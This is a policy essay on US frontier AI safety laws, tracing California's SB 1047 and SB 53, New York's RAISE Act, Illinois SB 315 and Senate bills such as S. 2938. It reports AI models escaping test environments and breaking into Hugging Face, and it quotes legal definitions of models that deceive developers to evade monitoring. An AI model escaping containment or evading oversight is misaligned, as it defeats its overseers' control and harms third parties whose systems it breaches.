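In a 2024 analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought much of the alarm was misplaced. They called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers themselves controlled. This answers the fear that downloadable models would need a kill switch, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about liability, because a developer also had to take reasonable care over how others might modify its model.

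Eight of California's members of Congress, all Democrats, asked Newsom to veto the state bill if it passed (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

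Wiener made many concessions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions by 22 August. That month he dropped a proposed regulatory division and criminal penalties for lying to the state, and he greatly limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Several changes followed requests from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it.

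The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

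### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model was used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

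In the message, Newsom did not seem opposed to regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

But the objection about size is weak. If small models are also dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover them too, not to leave large ones unregulated. The objection also doesn't explain why Newsom then signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and added a test of company revenue that limited its main duties to even fewer developers. SB 53 also doesn't distinguish between high-risk and basic uses.

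### The governor's experts and the second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state develop AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard for the industry to dismiss the group as Wiener's allies.

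The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. That September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced much of SB 53 to the report in its analysis of the bill. The experts recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and compared the danger of secrecy with the tobacco industry's concealment of the link between smoking and cancer. They wanted mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also suggested protecting employees who warn in good faith about dangers even when no law has been broken, and they stressed independent evaluation.

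SB 53 began 2025 as a much smaller bill, with whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that SB 1047 had also proposed. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Wiener waited for the governor's expert report before adding the more contentious parts. On 9 July he announced transparency requirements based on the report's principle of "trust, but verify" (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The amended bill cited the report in its findings, which made it awkward for Newsom to veto.

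Further amendments in early September were meant, according to the committee, to address opponents' concerns. They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to update who was covered. But the final bill broadened the definition of catastrophic harm, lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries in a July version to 50.

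Two of these changes went against the experts' advice. The report favoured independent evaluation, and it warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build risky models. Business groups quoted that warning in their letter opposing the bill. The report made it easier for Newsom to sign a frontier AI law but didn't determine the law's contents.

### SB 53 as signed

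The law requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about the risk, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they use outside assessors.

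The state does not set a minimum standard for these frameworks, but a company that breaks its own published framework violates the law. A company that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives earlier voluntary promises some legal force, but companies can also avoid violations by promising less.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries give the state some information about models the public has never used, although each developer decides how to assess the risks.

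The whistleblower rules protect employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and large companies must provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that making such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

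The September amendments to SB 53 excluded contractors from its new whistleblower protections. AI companies often use outside testers, and one who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen would not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing who qualifies. The word "illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53.

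Employees can sue over retaliation. Only the attorney general can seek fines for breaches of the other rules, and only from large developers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models and companies** | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Survived in altered form |
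| **Safety plan** | Published plan, with a duty of reasonable care | Published framework, with no minimum standard | Survived, but weaker |
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| **Unreasonably dangerous models** | No release, and no internal use beyond training and evaluation | No ban | Dropped |
| **Independent audits** | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; mostly actual harm | Survived, but narrower |
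| **Whistleblowers** | Protected | Protected, if their job involves critical risks | Survived |
| **Maximum fines** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Survived, but much smaller |
| **Oversight board** | New Board of Frontier Models | None; the Department of Technology advises on definitions | Dropped |
| **Cloud providers** | Checks on customers training large models | None | Dropped |
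| **CalCompute** | Planned | Planned, if the state funds it | Survived |

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Support in the Senate was almost the same for both bills. Senators gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. The governor's decision changed, however, and there are four main explanations.

The simplest explanation for Newsom's different decisions is that the second bill asked for much less. It left out every provision that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model. Most of the large developers already published something like the required framework, often because of promises they made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Winshell (2025) attributed the law's weakness to industry lobbying in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The September amendments support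 this view, since business groups thanked legislators for them while still opposing the bill.

The working group allowed Newsom to present SB 53 as the result of his own process instead of a retreat from his veto. That alone was probably not enough to get him to sign the bill, since Wiener dropped the audits even though they were close to what the experts wanted.

Industry opposition also softened. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear on the committee's list of registered opponents, but trade associations representing large technology companies do. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Opposition softened partly because the bill was weaker, so it shouldn't count as a fully separate cause.

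The last explanation is the lack of federal action. In his veto message, Newsom had cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of a better approach. By September 2025, President Trump had cancelled Biden's order and renamed the institute. Newsom, a Democrat with national ambitions, also had more to gain by opposing Trump than by waiting for federal action. But Congress had passed no frontier AI law in 2024 either, so federal inaction is a better explanation for Newsom's greater interest in signing a bill than for his choice of bill.

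Two bills are too few to separate these causes completely. The weaker content seems to have mattered most, because Wiener had to keep making concessions even after the report had improved the bill's chances. The episode fits the prediction that an ally in the legislature will win attention or weakened content when someone unfriendly can block the bill. Supporters also had little to threaten Newsom with, because he was in his final term as governor and would not face re-election.

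### The first year and the OpenAI incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and an early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of the frameworks that companies write for themselves. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

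A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Neither this break-in nor the similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta reported days later triggered California's law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The gap follows from the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident (AGORA):

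- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury. At Hugging Face, nobody was hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. This requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. Control may well have failed, but again there were no casualties.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. This is the closest fit because it requires no actual harm, but escaping from a test is not necessarily deception.

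State officials said the OpenAI hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Wiener blamed Newsom's veto of the original bill and told Pho that the governor should have accepted it.

Wiener is probably right about the reporting duty. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report, though it could have disputed how much the risk had increased. It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The September 2025 amendments to Wiener's second bill narrowed its reporting duty by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

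On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin writes that it was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, but perhaps not a model that escaped without breaking into anyone else's system.

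It is otherwise hard to judge how well the law has worked, because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries until 1 January 2027.

### Newsom changes course

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In the same order, he brought together another group of experts and asked them how the state and companies could shut down dangerous models.

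Two months later the administration published 85 pages of recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

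The new plan goes further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, while the new plan would let the state order them to do it. Newsom's role on Wiener's two bills was to decide whether to sign them, but he started this process himself, which makes him a champion under the broad definition used here.

An unflattering explanation for the timing is that Newsom embraced the toughest measures with only a few months left in office, so another governor would probably have to sign them and deal with the industry's response. But the escapes became public just weeks before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, leaving little time for a new law. Both probably mattered. He might not have changed course without the incidents, but leaving office made it easier to do so.

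### Who takes over in Sacramento

Wiener is leaving to take Pelosi's seat in the US House (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). State senators Jerry McNerney and Josh Becker are the most visible candidates to replace him as California's leading legislator on catastrophic AI risk.

McNerney, a former member of Congress, wrote SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026. It creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety. McNerney now proposes safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, which Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, calls the first of its kind. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, another 2026 law, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

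Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on his administration's recommendations. He planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any of the bills passed. When asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he bristled and said he was doing his job. An executive order can save time, but it can't create the new legal powers the plan needs, and his successor could withdraw it.

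That successor is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who was previously California's attorney general and President Biden's health secretary. Neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's September guidelines during the campaign, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

Becerra became much more specific after winning. In November he called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", most of which Wiener had to give up to get a law signed.

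Becerra's position is therefore more favourable than Newsom's was in 2024, but he has not yet had to choose between a finished bill and the companies lobbying against it. Whether he calls a special session of the legislature will be an early sign of his priorities. Newsom favours a special session because the new laws could take effect sooner, but the decision will probably fall to Becerra because the new legislature is due to be sworn in on 7 December.

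## New York's RAISE Act and bills in other states

New York governors can, in effect, edit a bill after the legislature has passed it, whereas Governor Newsom could block Scott Wiener's first bill in California but not edit it. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of its text, so the wording of New York's frontier AI law now comes mostly from California.

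### The bill that Bores and Gounardes passed

Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat in the State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat in the State Senate, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores had worked at the software company Palantir before joining the Assembly, and Gounardes had already sponsored a law on children's data. Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the bill on 27 March 2025, six months after the veto of California's SB 1047. Two of the bill's 12 listed co-sponsors, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, are Republicans.

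The sponsors narrowed the bill before the vote. An early print from the New York State Senate covered every model made by distillation, or using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final version covered a distilled model only if the computing power to train it cost more than $5 million. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the remaining duties to seatbelts and airbags. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

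New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, resembles a shorter SB 1047. It had no shutdown requirement, independent audits or whistleblower protection, but it forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included using the model inside the company for most purposes other than developing or testing it.

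Developers also had to publish a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. As under SB 1047, they had to report some near misses, which would probably have included OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

### How a New York governor rewrites a bill

Under the state constitution, the governor can sign a bill or return it with objections, and two-thirds of each chamber can then override the veto (New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*). In practice, the governor can also use a chapter amendment, signing the bill in exchange for the legislature's agreement to pass a second bill that changes it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* notes that the changes can alter a bill's basic intent.

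New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) describes how New York's governor changes bills after the legislature passes them. The legislature's 213 members pass a bill in June, and in December the governor, the sponsors, legislative leaders and their staff renegotiate it in private. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues a memo listing the changes, and the sponsors commit to having both chambers pass those changes in the next session. Hochul vetoed about one bill in eight, a slightly lower rate than her three predecessors, perhaps because she often used these amendments.

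The governor has the stronger position in these talks because a veto leaves the sponsors with nothing, while accepting the changes lets them say that their bill became law. The RAISE Act had far more than the two-thirds of the Senate needed for an override, but this was not much of a threat, because overriding a governor of one's own party can be much riskier for a legislator than voting for a popular safety bill in June.

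In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a reasonable criticism of the ban on unsafe models, since the bill never defined how much risk was unreasonable. But Hochul's proposal, almost a copy of SB 53, removed the ban instead of making it more specific.

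The sponsors improved on that proposal. Hochul had wanted to give developers 15 days to report an incident, and to require a report only once it had definitely happened, Route Fifty reported. The sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline, starting when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and won a new oversight office. Hochul probably had her own reasons to settle. She signed a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted, and she presented the law as protection that the federal government would not provide. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and welcomed the law's alignment with California's.

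### What changed between June and March

The table compares the June bill with the agreed rewrite, published by the New York State Senate.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some distilled models | More than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| **Companies with the main duties** | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
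| **Scale of harm** | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| **Unreasonably dangerous models** | No release, and no internal use beyond development and testing | No ban |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; mostly actual harm |
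| **Risks from internal use** | No regular reports | Confidential summary, normally every three months |
| **Maximum fines** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Supervision** | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |
| **Registration** | None | Every two years, with fees to cover the office's costs |
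| **Start date** | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The revenue test lets some well-funded companies avoid the main duties. For example, the June bill would have applied in full to a start-up that had raised $2 billion and spent $400 million training a frontier model but sold nothing. Under the amended law, the same start-up would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The attorney general also couldn't fine it under the Act for failing to report, because those fines apply only to large developers.

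The 72-hour reporting deadline was the sponsors' most visible gain, but it covers less than it appears to because the rewritten act uses California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet that definition, so a developer in the same position next year would probably not have to report it in New York either.

The new office may matter more. It can write regulations and require additional reports, and the companies it supervises fund it, so it depends less on the annual state budget. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. That is fair for the deadline and the office, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that New York and California require identical safety frameworks. California's law also protects whistleblowers, unlike New York's.

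The outcome, like that of SB 53, fits the prediction about legislative allies who face an unfriendly gatekeeper. Bores and Gounardes got a little more than Hochul first offered, but none of the provisions that could have stopped a model's release.

### Preparing to enforce the law

The office, known as DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director. DIGIT opened registration on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit,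 which was still hiring, to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws.

Hochul had also become more ambitious by then. In September, after AI agents at several companies escaped from test environments, she said the state could look into an AI "kill switch" and accused Trump of abdicating responsibility.

Bores ran in a congressional primary in 2026. Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a second bill, RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, even if they have no product to sell. State-licensed examiners would check the developers' safety practices, and the developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research.

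The bill goes well beyond the June 2025 text. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities. If both chambers pass the bill in 2027, the governor can again renegotiate it before signing, so her new interest in kill switches matters more than another near-unanimous vote.

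### Illinois adds audits

Illinois passed the third state law with much less conflict. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 in May 2026 and the House 110 to 0. Governing (2026) reported that AI companies supported it. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it in July and said Congress and the president should be passing similar laws (Daily Herald).

The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of large developers, a requirement similar to one Wiener had dropped from SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audits begin in 2028. The firm thinks the three states' similar laws have in effect created a national standard. Their similarity may help explain the companies' support, because the third law adds little new work apart from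 the audit.

A competing Illinois bill, *SB3444*, was much more favorable to developers. It would have shielded them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill stalled in the Senate the day after SB 315 passed there.

SB 315 shows that a sympathetic governor and legislature can add a demanding provision without a public fight, but it is weak evidence about whether they would have done so if the industry had opposed it.

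### Republican sponsors in Utah and Michigan

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. It would have required the largest AI companies to publish plans for managing risks to public safety and to children. Fiefia put support among Utah voters at 90% in his announcement of the bill (Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*). A House committee backed the bill unanimously, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

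On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). Officials had spoken to Fiefia several times in the preceding weeks, urging him to drop the bill and telling him no changes would make it acceptable, according to the newsletter Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the memo as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in the states.

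During the floor debate, Fiefia described a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio (2026)). Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had argued publicly that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), but the bill never reached him.

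The timing strongly suggests that the White House killed the bill, although it doesn't prove what persuaded Snider. The bill failed despite its child-safety provisions, even though Trump's December order had proposed exempting state child-safety laws from federal preemption. Republican legislators have been willing to regulate companion chatbots but seem much less willing to defy the president over frontier models.

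Illinois also acted against the wishes of the Trump administration, which had warned states to wait for a national framework, according to Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* (2026). But Pritzker could expect Democratic voters to approve of defying Trump, while a Republican leader in Utah had good reason to fear that Republican voters would disapprove. Mediation theory predicts this difference.

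In Michigan, Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced a bill on frontier AI in 2025 with transparency rules, whistleblower protections and third-party audits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). On audits and whistleblowers, it went further than the bill New York's Democrats passed that June. Lightner's bill has not become law.

### Counting the state bench

In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counted three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Democrats control the government in all three.

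Connecticut partly counts as a fourth state because its legislature passed SB 5, a broad AI bill that includes some duties for frontier developers. Democratic senator James Maroney led the bill. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto an earlier AI bill in 2024, according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*, but planned to sign SB 5 (LexBlog).

Legislators also introduced frontier bills in Massachusetts, Nebraska and Tennessee (IAPP, *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*) and companion House and Senate bills in Minnesota (LexBlog). The Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text. As far as published accounts show, state frontier bills have either passed both chambers or never received a floor vote, though Utah's came closest to being an exception.

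Five legislators led the three full state laws: Wiener, Bores, Gounardes and the chief sponsor in each Illinois chamber. Adding Wright, Maroney, Fiefia, Lightner and the lead sponsors in the other four states brings the total to about 14. Sponsors of competing bills in Illinois and newer ones in California might raise it to 20, out of roughly 7,400 state legislators nationwide.

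## US senators and their bipartisan AI risk bills

Since 2023, at least ten of the 100 US senators have written or negotiated a measure on catastrophic AI risk, or convened talks on one. That is a far larger share than in the state legislatures. But no Senate bill on the subject had reached a recorded floor vote by early December 2026.

### Licences and forums in 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in 2023. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told them he would support an agency to license the most capable models. In September, the two senators published a framework centered on the same idea.

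The plan from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, companies would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their data and report incidents. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted to let victims sue AI companies, limit transfers of advanced models to China and Russia, and protect children. They did not turn the licensing plan into a bill.

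Chuck Schumer was in a better position to act because, as majority leader, he controlled the Senate's schedule. He and three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine closed forums between September and December 2023, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In a May 2024 report, the group recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research but left the writing of laws to the committees.

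### A narrower plan in 2024

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, sent Schumer's group a framework limited to extreme AI risks. It was the first such framework in Congress, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office. It would have required developers to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but not loss of control, and it covered only future models more advanced than any that existed at the time.

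On 19 December 2024, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined the four in introducing the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which was based on the framework. It would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed official. FedScoop reported that the office would issue a "take-home test" for developers to check their own systems for extreme risks. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the bill would also have required developers to follow standards for security and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and would have prohibited the deployment of risky models.

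That session of Congress ended 15 days later, and the bill lapsed. Romney was retiring, so its lead sponsor could not reintroduce it.

### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53, with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California and New York, but sets no revenue or cost threshold. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The European Commission can change its own threshold much more easily.

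Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy would have to set up a programme for testing these systems. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system.

The department would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes:

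- loss of control;
- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming", or deceiving the people who design or operate the system;
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

Attempting any of these would also count. Some of the definitions are very broad. For example, loss of control includes a system operating "beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which could cover an ordinary software bug.

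A developer that did not comply could not sell its system, publish its weights or otherwise give outsiders access. It would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum. A year of violation would cost at least $365 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Under S. 2938, a developer could release a model that did badly on every test, as long as the developer had taken part in the testing and supplied whatever the department requested. In this respect the bill is weaker than SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, which both included bans on unreasonably dangerous models.

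Any stricter rules would come later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and then update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

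The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill but called for developers to disclose information before they begin training a model or use it internally. The escapes of July 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so a rule tied to deployment would have applied too late. But the bill may be stronger than this criticism suggests, because it defines a developer to include anyone taking steps to start a training run, and the duty to answer the department's requests does not depend on deployment. The department might therefore get the information early, but only if it knew to request it.

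The bill has two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who joined in March 2026. In June it was still in the Commerce Committee, where Blackburn was the only cosponsor among the 28 members, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. There is no public record of the committee acting on it since.

### Why senators pair up across parties

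Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a senator who is serious about passing a law looks for a partner in the other party. Partners on AI risk often want the same bill for different reasons.

Hawley mainly wants to hold large technology companies responsible for their products. The day after introducing S. 2938, he and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a bill to let people sue over harm from AI systems. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, compares AI to a defective toy car. He and Blackburn had also been among the strongest Republican opponents of Ted Cruz's attempt to block state AI laws, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). The Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

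Blumenthal has long worked on consumer protection. He was Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, and Hawley once held the same office in Missouri. That background may help explain why both prefer disclosure, penalties and lawsuits.

Romney's group was more concerned with national security. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee in 2024, and Moran wanted American companies to keep "a competitive edge over our adversaries". These senators saw protecting models from hostile states as part of winning the race with China.

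S. 2938's definition of an adverse AI incident covers both foreign weapons and labour markets, reflecting the breadth of its sponsors' concerns. This range gives senators from both parties a reason to support the bill, but it could leave the Energy Department with a programme too broad to run well.

Having two sponsors from opposite parties is also poor evidence that a bill could get 60 votes, especially if one of them is an outlier in their party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September 2026, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed competition with China. But another Republican, Ashley Moody, asked about incident reporting, so Hawley may not be entirely alone.

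### The case against licensing

Opponents' most common argument is that a licence would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Ernst told the hearing, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Hawley answered that a company that builds a product recklessly should be responsible for the harm it causes. That is a reason to have rules, but it doesn't address how much they would slow companies down. Romney's group replied more directly by covering only the very largest models and presenting the safeguards as a defence against foreign adversaries.

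Other critics worry that licensing would protect the companies that are already ahead. IBM argued against an AI licensing regime in 2023, and Altman's support for one made some people question his motives. Blumenthal and Hawley tried to reduce this danger by including strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff in their framework. Those rules might stop companies from capturing the regulator, but they would do little to help a small company afford a licence. The objection applies less to S. 2938 because the bill requires no licence and few small companies can yet pay for 10^26 operations.

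A third objection is that compulsory testing would turn into licensing anyway. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". The plan for permanent oversight supports this reading, since it must recommend licensing requirements. But the Energy Department could not adopt them by itself. Congress would have to pass another law, and deciding then, with evidence from the tests, would be a sensible way to settle the dispute.

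The same commentator pointed out that the bill provides no new funding. The bill also has no rules for protecting the code and weights that developers hand over, though a government collection of the most advanced models would be an obvious target for spies.

### The September letter and the negotiators' draft

In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and AI company employees had warned of extinction. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender quoted.

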